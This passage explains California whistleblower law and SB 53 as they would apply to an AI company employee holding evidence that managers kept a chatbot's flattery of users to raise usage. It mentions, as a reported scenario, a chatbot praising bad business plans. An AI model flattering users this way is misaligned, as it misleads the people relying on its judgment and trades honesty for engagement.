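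California's general whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe the law has been broken and report it to a government agency or to someone at the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator like METR or to a newspaper. SB 53, the state's newer law for frontier AI companies, protects certain safety staff who warn of catastrophic risks, but a chatbot that praises bad business plans falls far short of the law's threshold, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

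An OpenAI employee with a message showing that managers kept HH's flattery for the sake of usage would therefore be safest taking it to a state attorney general and tying it to a possible breach of consumer law, such as a misleading public promise. The employee would have much less protection for giving the same message to a reporter, even though the public would be most likely to see it through the press.
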